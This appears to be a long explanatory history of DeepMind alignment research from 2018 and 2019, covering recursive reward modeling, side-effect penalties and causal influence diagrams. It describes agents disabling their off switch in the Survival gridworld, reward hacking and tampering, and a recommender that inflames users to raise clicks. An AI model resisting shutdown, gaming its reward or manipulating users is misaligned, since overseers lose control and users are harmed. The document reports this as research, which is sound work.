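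The paper uses this form to connect the method with computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. Finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly. Problems whose solutions are quick to check make up the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that some of them can't be solved quickly. Leike, Krueger and colleagues cite this belief in support of their second assumption. Each further level of helpers adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Since mathematicians can write nearly all the statements they care about with a finite number of these, Leike and colleagues suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

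Paul Christiano, who originated iterated amplification, called the analogy "loose" on the forum because training doesn't find the best possible action at each level. The analogy also assumes that a human can check results quickly and reliably. People can do this for a round trip but not for a novel.

### The explainer on the forum

The passages of the blog post quoted under Vika's entry follow the paper closely and state the agent alignment problem in exactly the same words. They describe the interaction between user and agent, the split between learning what to do and learning how to do it, and earlier work on backflips and Atari games. They also say the paper builds on "our earlier categorization of AI safety problems", which connects it to the September post.

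Another quoted passage, headed "Scaling up", covers the recursive form in five sentences. It presents the second assumption as a condition, saying that the method could build up from simple tasks to complex ones if "evaluation is easier than behavior". It then calls recursive reward modeling "an instance of iterated amplification" and links to Christiano's work. The paper's corresponding sentence is more exact, adding that reward modeling takes the place of supervised or imitation learning, a difference that turned out to matter in the comments.

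The phrase "new safety research agenda" comes from the forum entry's title. The quoted explainer calls the paper new and describes its contents as "a research direction", which is also the paper's subtitle. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" presents its contribution more modestly, as combining existing work into "one coherent narrative" and adding detail about challenges and remedies. Wei Dai's question about what was new was mostly about the forum title.

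### The exchange with Wei Dai and Christiano

Wei Dai's question had practical implications. In an earlier post, Christiano had proposed applying reward modeling recursively. If DeepMind was now doing the same, Christiano's programme would gain resources, which pleased Wei Dai, but the field would not gain a second approach that might succeed if the first failed.

Leike answered, "I'm not entirely sure". The DeepMind team had understood amplification differently, as training a system to imitate an expert's reasoning. The paper illustrates that approach with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might divide it into smaller questions about the population, how many pineapples each person eats and how long shops store them, and a system could learn to do the same. Recursive reward modeling instead divides up only the evaluation and leaves the agent free to do the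 task in any way. Leike couldn't see what the broader meaning of amplification would exclude.

Christiano replied by defining the scheme as alternating between amplification, which makes an agent more capable, and distillation, which trains an efficient new agent on the result. If the process starts with an aligned agent and both steps preserve alignment, the final agent should be aligned too. Christiano valued the scheme because it splits a hard problem into two that look easier, but he expected at least one of them to contain almost all the difficulty.

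Recursive reward modeling fits this definition. The user and the helpers together form the amplified system, and training an agent on their judgements is the distillation. Christiano confirmed this and added that, as far as he understood, DeepMind's team had arrived at the idea "mostly independently". He also regretted that naming such a general framework might make it harder for others to get credit for ideas within it.

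This answered Wei Dai's question about the relationship between the two programmes, though people went on using "iterated amplification" in different ways. In December 2022, Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that most people still understood it as the version based on imitation. That narrower version is a different algorithm with different weaknesses, since it doesn't take advantage of evaluating being easier than doing.

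An anonymous commenter in the thread also asked about the logical formula, because they couldn't see how dividing 1+2+3+4 into smaller sums resembled "for every y". In the paper, the second agent just responds with "an assisting behavior y", which doesn't explain why the formula should cover every y. Leike explained that the sums belonged to the imitation approach, then gave the critic example, which involves a plan and its largest weakness. The commenter replied that this example "definitely clears things up".

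Wei Dai's other objection was that the human judgement behind the feedback is known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations. A powerful agent maximizing reward might change the user's surroundings so much that the user's approval no longer means anything. Wei Dai thought this could count as a kind of reward hacking, but couldn't find the problem discussed in the paper.

Leike agreed that this was "an obviously important problem" and said the team was thinking about it, but that it was out of scope. The paper considers the case of one agent and one user, which Leike regarded as the hardest technical part of alignment. It also sets aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences.

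Wei Dai did not accept that division, and gave the example of a user who is an AI whose values give sensible answers in familiar situations and random ones everywhere else. An agent that maximized those values could end up in situations where the answers were random. It would still be aligned with the user on a simple definition, which few people would accept. The problem arises, then, even with a single user. Wei Dai suggested that DeepMind might defend its choice as practice on an easier problem, but should then make clear what would remain unsolved, so that readers didn't think alignment was easier than it is.

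Leike didn't answer this in the thread, so the main technical disagreement there stayed unresolved. Wei Dai's reply scored 25 points, and Leike's comment about scope scored 9. The first objection soon led to two more posts. Wei Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* asks how to stop "aligned" AIs from accidentally corrupting human values. Machine learning systems tend to fail on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and Wei Dai saw no reason to think human values were different. The other post argues that designers shouldn't start by assuming that people are safe. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page lists 21 and 30 comments on the two posts, compared with 12 on the DeepMind entry.

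### From game-playing agents to language models

Leike, Krueger and colleagues released the paper on a public preprint server, whose record lists one version and no journal or conference. The paper reached many machine learning researchers through later work on language models. In 2019 Leike contrasted DeepMind's focus on agents that act in the world with OpenAI's interest in question answering and language models. He moved to OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, according to Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

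Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the loop to GPT-3 and called the results InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and first trained the model on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. An RL algorithm then trained the language model to maximize the predicted reward. Judges preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

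Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for the goal of training models to act "in accordance with the user's intention", but they credit the method to earlier experiments with human preferences and two later projects on language models. The citation is strong evidence that the paper influenced how the field described its aim, and weaker evidence that it supplied the technique. Leike was one of the two leads of Ouyang and colleagues' team, so the citation doesn't really show that outsiders had taken up the paper's ideas.

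InstructGPT also departed from the 2018 design in two respects. The contractors who judged the answers were mostly not the customers who had written the prompts, so Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mainly their labellers and researchers. The 2018 paper had set aside the question of whose preferences to follow, but it came up as soon as the method was used in a product. Most of the comparisons were also between answers the model had produced before RL, although the 2018 paper had recommended feedback throughout training. The AI company Anthropic came closer to that recommendation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), updating both the reward model and the policy about once a week with fresh human feedback.

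In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, called recursive reward modeling the basis of the company's main direction. Leike and his coauthors didn't expect ordinary human feedback to be enough for AGI, because models might learn to tell people what they wanted to hear. They described three models that could assist people. One wrote chapter summaries so that people could judge a summary of a whole book, another found quotations on the web to support its answers, and a third criticized its own output. On a summarization task, its criticism helped people find 50% more flaws on average.

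The critic had much the same role as the second agent in Leike's forum example, but with only one level of recursion and on a task that people could already do fairly well. The question of accumulating errors also remained open. OpenAI listed as one of the plan's limitations that AI assistance could amplify subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.

By the end of 2022 Leike had also adopted a less ambitious goal. The 2018 paper asked for methods that would keep working for agents with superhuman abilities and called anything less "a stopgap". In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that recursive reward modeling wouldn't scale indefinitely, but that it only had to work well enough to supervise AI systems doing alignment research, and those systems could then find something better. This goal is easier to achieve, but it depends on people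 being able to recognize good alignment research.

There is much less evidence of the blog post's influence than of the paper's. LessWrong lists four later posts that mention Vika's forum entry, including one about OpenAI's superalignment team, which Leike co-led. A wiki article, *Human safety problem*, cites the thread along with Wei Dai's two posts, so the thread had some influence through an objection to the paper. The 79th issue of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* was named after recursive reward modeling but received no comments on LessWrong. None of this shows that anyone relied on the blog post's own text.

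### Is judging still easier than doing?

Leike made the fullest case for the second assumption, that evaluating work is often easier than producing it, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. The most relevant example was research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When the conference had two committees review the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

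That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't prove that the reviewers were right, since both committees could accept the same polished but mistaken paper. Leike acknowledged that people can learn to satisfy any such measure, and claimed only that the signal was useful.

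Leike also listed exceptions to the principle. It is very hard to tell whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog, though encrypting such a picture is easy. A reviewer who is not allowed to run suspicious code might find it easier to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw in it. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that the real question was whether the principle failed for the things people were interested in, and claimed that it held for academic research, including alignment research.

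*The Future of Facts* (2026) later divided the principle into separate claims about three gaps between producing and checking in language models. A model may recognize a fact it can't recall, check a solution it can't compute, or prefer a stronger model's writing to its own without being able to match it. The comparison with NP supports only the computational gap, and even that support rests on an unproved belief. The fantasy novel example depends on the aesthetic gap, where nobody can objectively measure whether the judge is right.

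For tasks with definite answers, theory now supports part of the assumption. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies reward models that take their scores from a language model's own probabilities. Its main theorem shows that such a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that chance starts at one in a billion and the factor is two, the model can learn to judge every answer correctly and still produce a right one only twice in a billion attempts. The paper also describes training reward models to verify round trips like those in the 2018 paper's example.

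*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) accepts that checking is typically easier than producing, but points out that somebody must first write the standard to check against. Judging one proposed answer requires recognition, while listing everything that should count as acceptable requires generation, and language models leave things out without any indication. This is a problem for recursive reward modeling, which needs a complete list of the aspects to evaluate. For example, a helper that is excellent at measuring heat may be useless to a user who never thought to ask about heat.

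Reward modeling also needs a judge that stays reliable while an agent trains against it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines a verifier as one that is sound, needs few resources to run, and remains robust under such training. It finds such verifiers only in formal areas such as mathematical proof, running programs and the rules of games. It cites the 2018 paper for the idea that a model's performance is limited by how well its judge can tell good from bad.

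The same work calculates how much a weak judge reduces the benefit of generating N answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. If the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the expected gain is ρ times what a perfect judge would achieve. In a simulation with 4,096 answers and ρ = 0.5, the weak judge achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain. A weak judge still helps here because the answers don't adapt to its mistakes. Training against one is more dangerous because the agent learns to produce the answers that the judge gets wrong. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites experiments from 2023 in which optimizing against a fixed reward model made the predicted reward rise while the true reward peaked and then fell, much as the Atari agent's had. Evaluation can therefore be easier than generation on ordinary answers and still fail as a training signal.

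## March 2019: penalties for side effects

With reward modeling, people fill the gaps in an objective by giving feedback. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, the March 2019 explainer, covered an approach that takes less work. The designer leaves the gaps in the reward function and adds one general penalty for disrupting the environment, instead of listing every vase, cable and pet that a robot should leave alone.

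### The vase and the omelette

Some tasks can't be done without disruption. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two robots. One has to reach its destination fast and would by default break a vase on the most direct route, though it could go round it. The other has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

A rule against ever doing anything irreversible would save the vase and forbid the omelette, however large the reward for making one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

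total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose walking round the vase loses the first robot 1 point, making the omelette gives the second 50, and breaking a vase or some eggs is a deviation of 0.3. With β = 10, the penalty for each breakage is 3 points, so the first robot takes the longer path and the second still cooks.

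### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes in ways the agent doesn't cause. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to an unrelated goal. The sushi is uneaten in the starting state, so an agent penalized for every departure from that state has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer eats it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

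The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But the baseline causes a problem in the Vase gridworld, where the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps being penalized for it after collecting the reward. The agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

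*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a stepwise inaction baseline to avoid offsetting. This baseline compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

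This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Both teams therefore use inaction rollouts, which simulate doing nothing for a while from the current state and from the baseline state, then compare the two futures. Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter with an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The penalty tracks the agent's ability to collect one point for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, but comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown, after which the agent collects nothing, gives a difference of 250.

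### Measuring the deviation

The DeepMind team's measures start from reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. With γᵣ = 1 this is the best achievable chance of ever arriving. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so delay counts as a partial loss. The experiments compared three measures:

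- Unreachability (UR) is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), or how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state.
- Relative reachability (RR) is (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0), the average loss of reachability over all states s in the set S.
- Attainable utility (AU) is (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)|. Each r in the set 𝓡 is an auxiliary reward function, and Vᵣ is the most reward the agent could collect under it.

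The Box gridworld shows why unreachability is too crude. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. After the push to the right, the agent can push the box back but ends up on the wrong side of it. Neither push lets it return to the starting state. Here is a simplified version with ten states, γᵣ = 1, β = 1 and a single penalty:

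| | Box into the corner | Box to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| States still reachable | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| UR penalty | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total with UR | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RR penalty | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total with RR | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With UR the agent pays the maximum either way and takes the short route. RR makes the corner expensive.

AU works on goals instead of states. Suppose the auxiliary goals are having the box by the door, having it in the corner and standing at the window. Before the push, they are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Afterwards, with the box in the corner, they are worth 0, 1 and 0.7. The penalty is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.37. If only losses counted, it would be 0.30. With one auxiliary reward function for each state, AU becomes a form of RR. But standard AU penalizes gains, which standard RR ignores, and this difference turned out to determine what an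 agent does about its off switch.

### What each combination did

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple RL agent with every combination of baseline and measure, with and without discounting, and with penalties either for losses alone or for all changes. They left out undiscounted AU because it had trouble converging. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. They used Sushi, Vase and Box, and added Survival, a world from Turner's work. In Survival, an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch.

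| World | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | RR and AU fail | All pass | All pass |
| Vase | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | All pass | Five of eight versions fail, one is mixed | All pass |
| Box | Pushes the box into the corner | UR fails | UR fails | UR fails |
| Survival | Disables the off switch | All pass | RR and AU fail if they count only losses | Not run |

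An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour. Box therefore tests whether a penalty prevents bad behaviour, while Sushi and Vase mostly test whether it introduces any.

A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose the penalty weight, β, using the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. For each combination, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on that measure. A pass therefore means that at least one of the eight values worked.

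The explainer attributed interference and offsetting to the choice of baseline, and the unwanted box move to the choice of deviation measure. In its table, UR fails Box with every baseline, and changing the measure fixes this. RR and AU fail Sushi only with the starting-state baseline, so changing the baseline is enough. UR passes Sushi, but for a bad reason. The agent can never return to the starting state there, so it receives the maximum penalty whatever it does and can't reduce it by interfering with the dish.

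The deviation measure can still hide the flaws of a bad baseline, and the post called it "a filter for the properties of the baseline". Undiscounted RR that counts only losses passes Vase even with the inaction baseline, because an agent with an intact vase can always break it later, so it has lost no options. With a discount of 0.99 and a vase that takes five steps to break, the reachability of the broken-vase state falls from 1 to about 0.95, which is enough to make the agent offset by putting the vase back. If RR also counts gains, the agent offsets even without discounting, because some states are reachable with an intact vase but not with a broken one.

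In Survival, the inaction baseline is a world where the agent is off. The agent can do more if it stays on, so only a penalty on gains in ability discourages it from disabling the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty can also discourage improvements people would want. They rank undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline among the best combinations on the first three worlds, but in Survival, the fourth, an agent penalized only for losses disables the switch.

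### From a forum comment to two papers and back

The plan for these experiments came from a comment on the Alignment Forum. DeepMind had released the first version of its relative reachability paper in June 2018. Meanwhile, Alex Turner of Oregon State University was working on the same problem in forum posts under the name TurnTrout. Turner had proposed a list of permitted changes, described "clingy" agents that stop everyone else from changing anything, and set out what a good measure should achieve. The post on clinginess seemed to rule out any simple measure, and Turner recalled worrying "that I had written myself out of a job".

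In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, also from 2018, Turner proposed a solution that measured changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals instead of effects on the world. This first version was much more elaborate than the later paper. Its ideal form covered every computable goal and gave the agent an impact budget in units no larger than the effect of making one paperclip.

Krakovna liked the test cases but doubted the penalty on gains. An off switch might be a supervisor's signal or an obstacle, and the agent cannot tell which from anything in the Survival world. In another comment under the same post, Krakovna broke Turner's method, relative reachability and an earlier proposal into four choices: the baseline, the core measure, whether gains count, and how to scale the penalty. Krakovna predicted what most of the options would do and called for an ablation study, which changes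 one part of a method at a time to find out what each contributes. Krakovna hoped to run one soon.

Each group then tested the other's measure alongside its own. Turner wrote up attainable utility preservation with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State, in a paper that explicitly follows Krakovna's division into baseline and deviation. They tested seven agents in five gridworlds, and only the full version of their method got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, the DeepMind team's measure, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues thought it failed because of its baseline and because it ignored gains, and they expected it to pass all five tests if it followed their choices on both. The second version of the DeepMind team's paper tested attainable utility alongside relative reachability. Each paper thanks the other's lead author.

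The blog summarized both papers in March 2019, and Krakovna noted in a linkpost on the forum that the results matched the comment's predictions. She also reported that the two ablations agreed except on one point. With the starting state as baseline, DeepMind's agents left the off switch alone, while Turner's disabled it. Turner and colleagues say their agent would have left it alone with a penalty weight above 1, but they used 0.67. The DeepMind team could choose much larger weights, which may explain the difference, though the two groups scaled their penalties differently.

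So forum users helped design this research, whereas in November 2018 they had mostly argued about finished work. But the forum version wasn't the easiest to read. One commenter asked for a clear, intuitive statement of the method, and another asked what they would miss by reading only the paper, because its notation seemed easier. Turner later agreed that the post hadn't communicated its key insights well, and wrote a new series, *Reframing Impact*, to explain them again.

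### What the explainer added

The explainer gave equal weight to DeepMind's relative reachability and a method from Oregon State and Berkeley, and presented them as different settings of the same few choices. Much of this comparison was already in the DeepMind paper, but someone who had read only Turner's paper would have seen relative reachability perform worse without learning how similar the two methods were. The linkpost reported that two groups had reached nearly the same results. That was probably the most useful fact in the exchange for a researcher deciding whether to build on either method.

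The passage quoted on the forum is a dense results section, with phrases such as "the difference-penalizing variant of undiscounted RR". Krakovna may have chosen it because forum readers already knew the background. The passage slightly simplifies the paper's results by stating that discounted penalties with the inaction baseline produce offsetting. The paper reports that AU sometimes avoided offsetting when only losses counted, probably because training hadn't converged.

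The clearest outside use of the post is still in the SafeAI workshop slides by Lindner and colleagues, which include its picture of offsetting. They worked at universities and a research institute in Switzerland, and were the kind of machine learning researchers the blog hoped to reach. They used the picture to make their own argument, placing it next to a case where offsetting is desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, the written paper by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, uses the same division into baseline, deviation and weight, but it cites the research papers and not the post, so a citation count would not show that they had seen the post.

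### The open door

The desirable case came from DeepMind. The explainer had called stepwise inaction "a better baseline anyway", but the team gave up that view the following year. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a NeurIPS 2020 paper by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, describes an agent that has to go to the shop. It opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Under the original inaction baseline the vase stays intact, which does give the agent a reason to close it.

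Krakovna and colleagues also tried to derive the penalty from a simpler principle. They argue that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place later, such as putting flowers in the vase. Their agent earns extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks. To prevent interference, they compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. If the agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the reference agent needs n′, the task contributes γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The agent can't gain by doing better than the reference agent, so it has no reason to save the sushi.

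In a deterministic world, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Under the paper's formal definition, interference occurs when some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the default policy with the task reward set to zero. In the Box world, an agent rewarded only for reversibility still caused a side effect, which the new method removed. In a harder puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural network approximation left about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

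This successor was more important than the workshop slides, but it provides little evidence of the explainer's reach because it came from the same team and cites the second version of the relative reachability paper rather than the explainer.

Going back to the inaction baseline also brought back the problem of the agent returning the vase to the belt. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Krakovna said the task reward should handle this, with the agent rewarded for every step in which the vase is intact. Krakovna had also become less keen on the Vase world. In its first version, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect more reward. The fix was to let a returned vase move out of the agent's reach.

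Lindner and colleagues give three reasons why a better task reward may not be enough. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harm that follows from finishing the task. Many tasks have no single finished state. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a new reason to avoid shutdown. They prefer to separate the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the steps it took to complete it, which it should undo. They suggest using a causal graph to distinguish the two, but only for tasks with a definite goal state.

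### Can a penalty ignore what people value?

These methods appeal because they seem to need no information about human values. Rohin Shah doubted this in a comment on Turner's 2018 post. He thought it would be hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do something useful. A penalty so high that the agent never acts would have met nearly all of Turner's stated criteria.

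Turner thought it was far too early to give up on a first formulation, and the experiments gave some support for this view. The AUP agents finished their tasks with randomly generated auxiliary goals, and Turner and colleagues found that as few as five were enough. Turner told AXRP (2021) that in later work on larger environments, a single uninformative goal worked well, and the agent sometimes did better at the original task than one trained on that task alone. Turner's intuitive explanation was that an agent's abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, a dead agent can't achieve anything. Turner wrote the next paper, on why optimal policies tend to seek power, to explain this formally.

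These results don't answer Shah's objection outside such environments. In a chaotic world, nearly any action eventually changes the weather, and a penalty based on a measure that can't distinguish a hurricane from a shower will either stop the agent from moving or fail to stop it from causing a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of its waste. The penalty may favor a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste, and changing the penalty's weight doesn't correct this.

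By 2021 Krakovna largely agreed with Shah, telling AXRP that a measure with no information about values probably couldn't be useful. Krakovna still saw a possible advantage in a separate penalty that includes some human preferences, because people could inspect that part of the reward on its own. This is a much smaller claim than the original. If the designers have to learn people's preferences anyway, the penalty has to be easier to learn than the whole objective to be worthwhile, and Krakovna was unsure that it would be.

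Using "doing nothing" as the default for comparison also causes problems. Krakovna and colleagues had already pointed out that if a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats incurs no penalty. Following the road would be a better default, but a designer would have to work out such a default for each kind of task.

The designer then has to set the penalty's weight, which Turner and colleagues call λ. They suggested starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their gridworlds, the agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1, because finishing ended all its other abilities and left a reward of 1 − λ. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a designer lowering the weight misses it, going straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

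Turner's later doubts were mostly about the people using the method. Turner told AXRP that even if researchers found a reliable way to limit impact, companies would compete to allow a little more of it, and one of them would eventually go too far. Turner included the same worry in a compiled list, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, and also noted there that it wasn't clear how limiting impact would stop a gradual drift towards a bad future. Turner was still interested in the method's practical use in making a robot that doesn't break things. The AUP paper became part of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

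### Work since then

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP and focuses on its weight, λ. The original method fixes λ in advance and measures impact with the agent's own estimates of what it could achieve. The 2026 version accepts other scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, using conformal methods (statistical procedures that tune a threshold to keep errors near a chosen rate). This gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, without assuming unlimited data.

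That answers the complaint about guesswork. But a limit on the rate of bad outcomes still permits some, which is acceptable for broken vases but much less so for the irreversible disasters that first drew Turner and Krakovna to the problem. The method also still compares each action with a chosen baseline action, so somebody has to know which action is a safe default.

Another line of work considers how an agent affects other people's options, rather than its own. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, had asked Turner why AUP protects the robot's abilities when the loss of a vase matters to its owner. Turner answered mainly that a designer can list the robot's possible actions but can't easily list a person's. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, a talk by the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith, the agent considers how its actions affect the future well-being and agency of others, including what they believe.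 McIlraith gives the example of a driver whose passenger says to turn right. The driver assumes that the passenger has checked for cyclists, turns, and kills one. The passenger's remark had physical effects only through the driver's false belief, so an agent in the passenger's seat would need to model what the driver was likely to infer.

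## August 2019: reward tampering and causal diagrams

The penalties in the March 2019 explainer are part of the reward, so an agent that can change its reward function can also remove them. A learned reward model has the same weakness. In August 2019, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter posted *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, which describes an agent that would gain nothing by changing its reward function.

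To argue this, the team needed a way to work out, before running a system, what it would have an incentive to influence. They used causal influence diagrams, which some of them had been developing since earlier that year.

### Reading an incentive from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are the decisions the agent makes, the utilities it tries to maximize, and chance events, which cover everything else. An arrow into a chance event or a utility shows what can affect it, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

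Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a program that picks posts for a social media user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They don't want the program to use polarizing posts to make the user click more predictably. The diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → model of the user's opinions → posts (the decision)
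- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks (the utility)
- posts → clicks

The program may have a reason to change the user's opinions, because a path leads from the decision through the influenced opinions to the utility. No arrow leads from the decision to the original opinions, so the program can't have a reason to use its posts to change those.

Everitt and colleagues proved that, in any diagram with a single decision, an agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. If such a path exists, the choice of numbers determines whether the agent has the incentive.

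The definition behind the theorem compares two expected utilities. Let U be the total utility and d some alternative decision. Write U(X_d) for the utility if X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U(X_d) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

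Suppose the user clicks on neutral posts 50% of the time, and these posts don't change the user's opinions. With their original opinions, the user would click on an inflammatory post only 40% of the time, but the post makes them angry, which raises the rate to 60%. The program therefore shows the inflammatory post. If it showed the same post but the user kept the opinions a neutral post would have left, the click rate would fall from 60% to 40%. The program's incentive to change the user's opinions is this gain of 20 percentage points.

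The proposed fix is to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The inflammatory post now scores 40 and the neutral one 50, so the program shows the neutral one. In the diagram, the influenced opinions no longer lead to the utility. The prediction is the hard part, because if the model learns from people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, it will include the influence the designers wanted to exclude. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

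### How the definitions changed

The February 2019 preprint defined incentives more broadly. Everitt and colleagues said an agent has an observation incentive for a variable if knowing it before deciding would help the agent, and an intervention incentive if controlling it would help. In their example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat, and its utility is the person's fitness. It can't see how active the person is, but it can see a step count from a fitness tracker.

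Knowing the person's activity would help, and the step count partly reveals it. An estimate of walking distance calculated only from the step count would add no information. Controlling the tracker's software would help, because a more accurate step count would lead to better recommendations. Controlling the person's activity would also help, because exercise improves fitness.

But this system only recommends calories, and in the diagram its recommendation doesn't affect how much anyone exercises. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that the old definitions counted things an agent couldn't bring about. Under those definitions, a chess program always had an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it couldn't cause it. Their new "control incentive" required the path to begin at the agent's decision, which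 excludes both the resignation and the exercise.

They made a similar correction for information. A pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair would like to know the altitude but can't respond to it. A "response incentive" for a variable exists only if every best policy reacts to changes in it. *Agent Incentives* illustrates this with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this imaginary case, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects grades, so the most accurate predictions respond indirectly to race. Gender carries no information about grades, so the predictions don't respond to it. If the university stops using the high school as an input, its predictions no longer respond to race.

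The AAAI conference paper of 2021 combined the two preprints and gave the older ideas their traditional names from decision analysis:

| Question about a variable | February 2019 | January 2020 | AAAI 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it help to know it? | Observation incentive | | Value of information |
| Would it help to control it? | Intervention incentive | | Value of control |
| Does every best policy respond to it? | | Response incentive | Response incentive |
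| Can the decision gain utility through it? | | Control incentive | Instrumental control incentive |

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. A diagram can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and somebody has to know the causal relationships before drawing it. Those relationships are easier to know for a reward process than usual, because the designers built much of the process themselves.

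### Two ways to tamper

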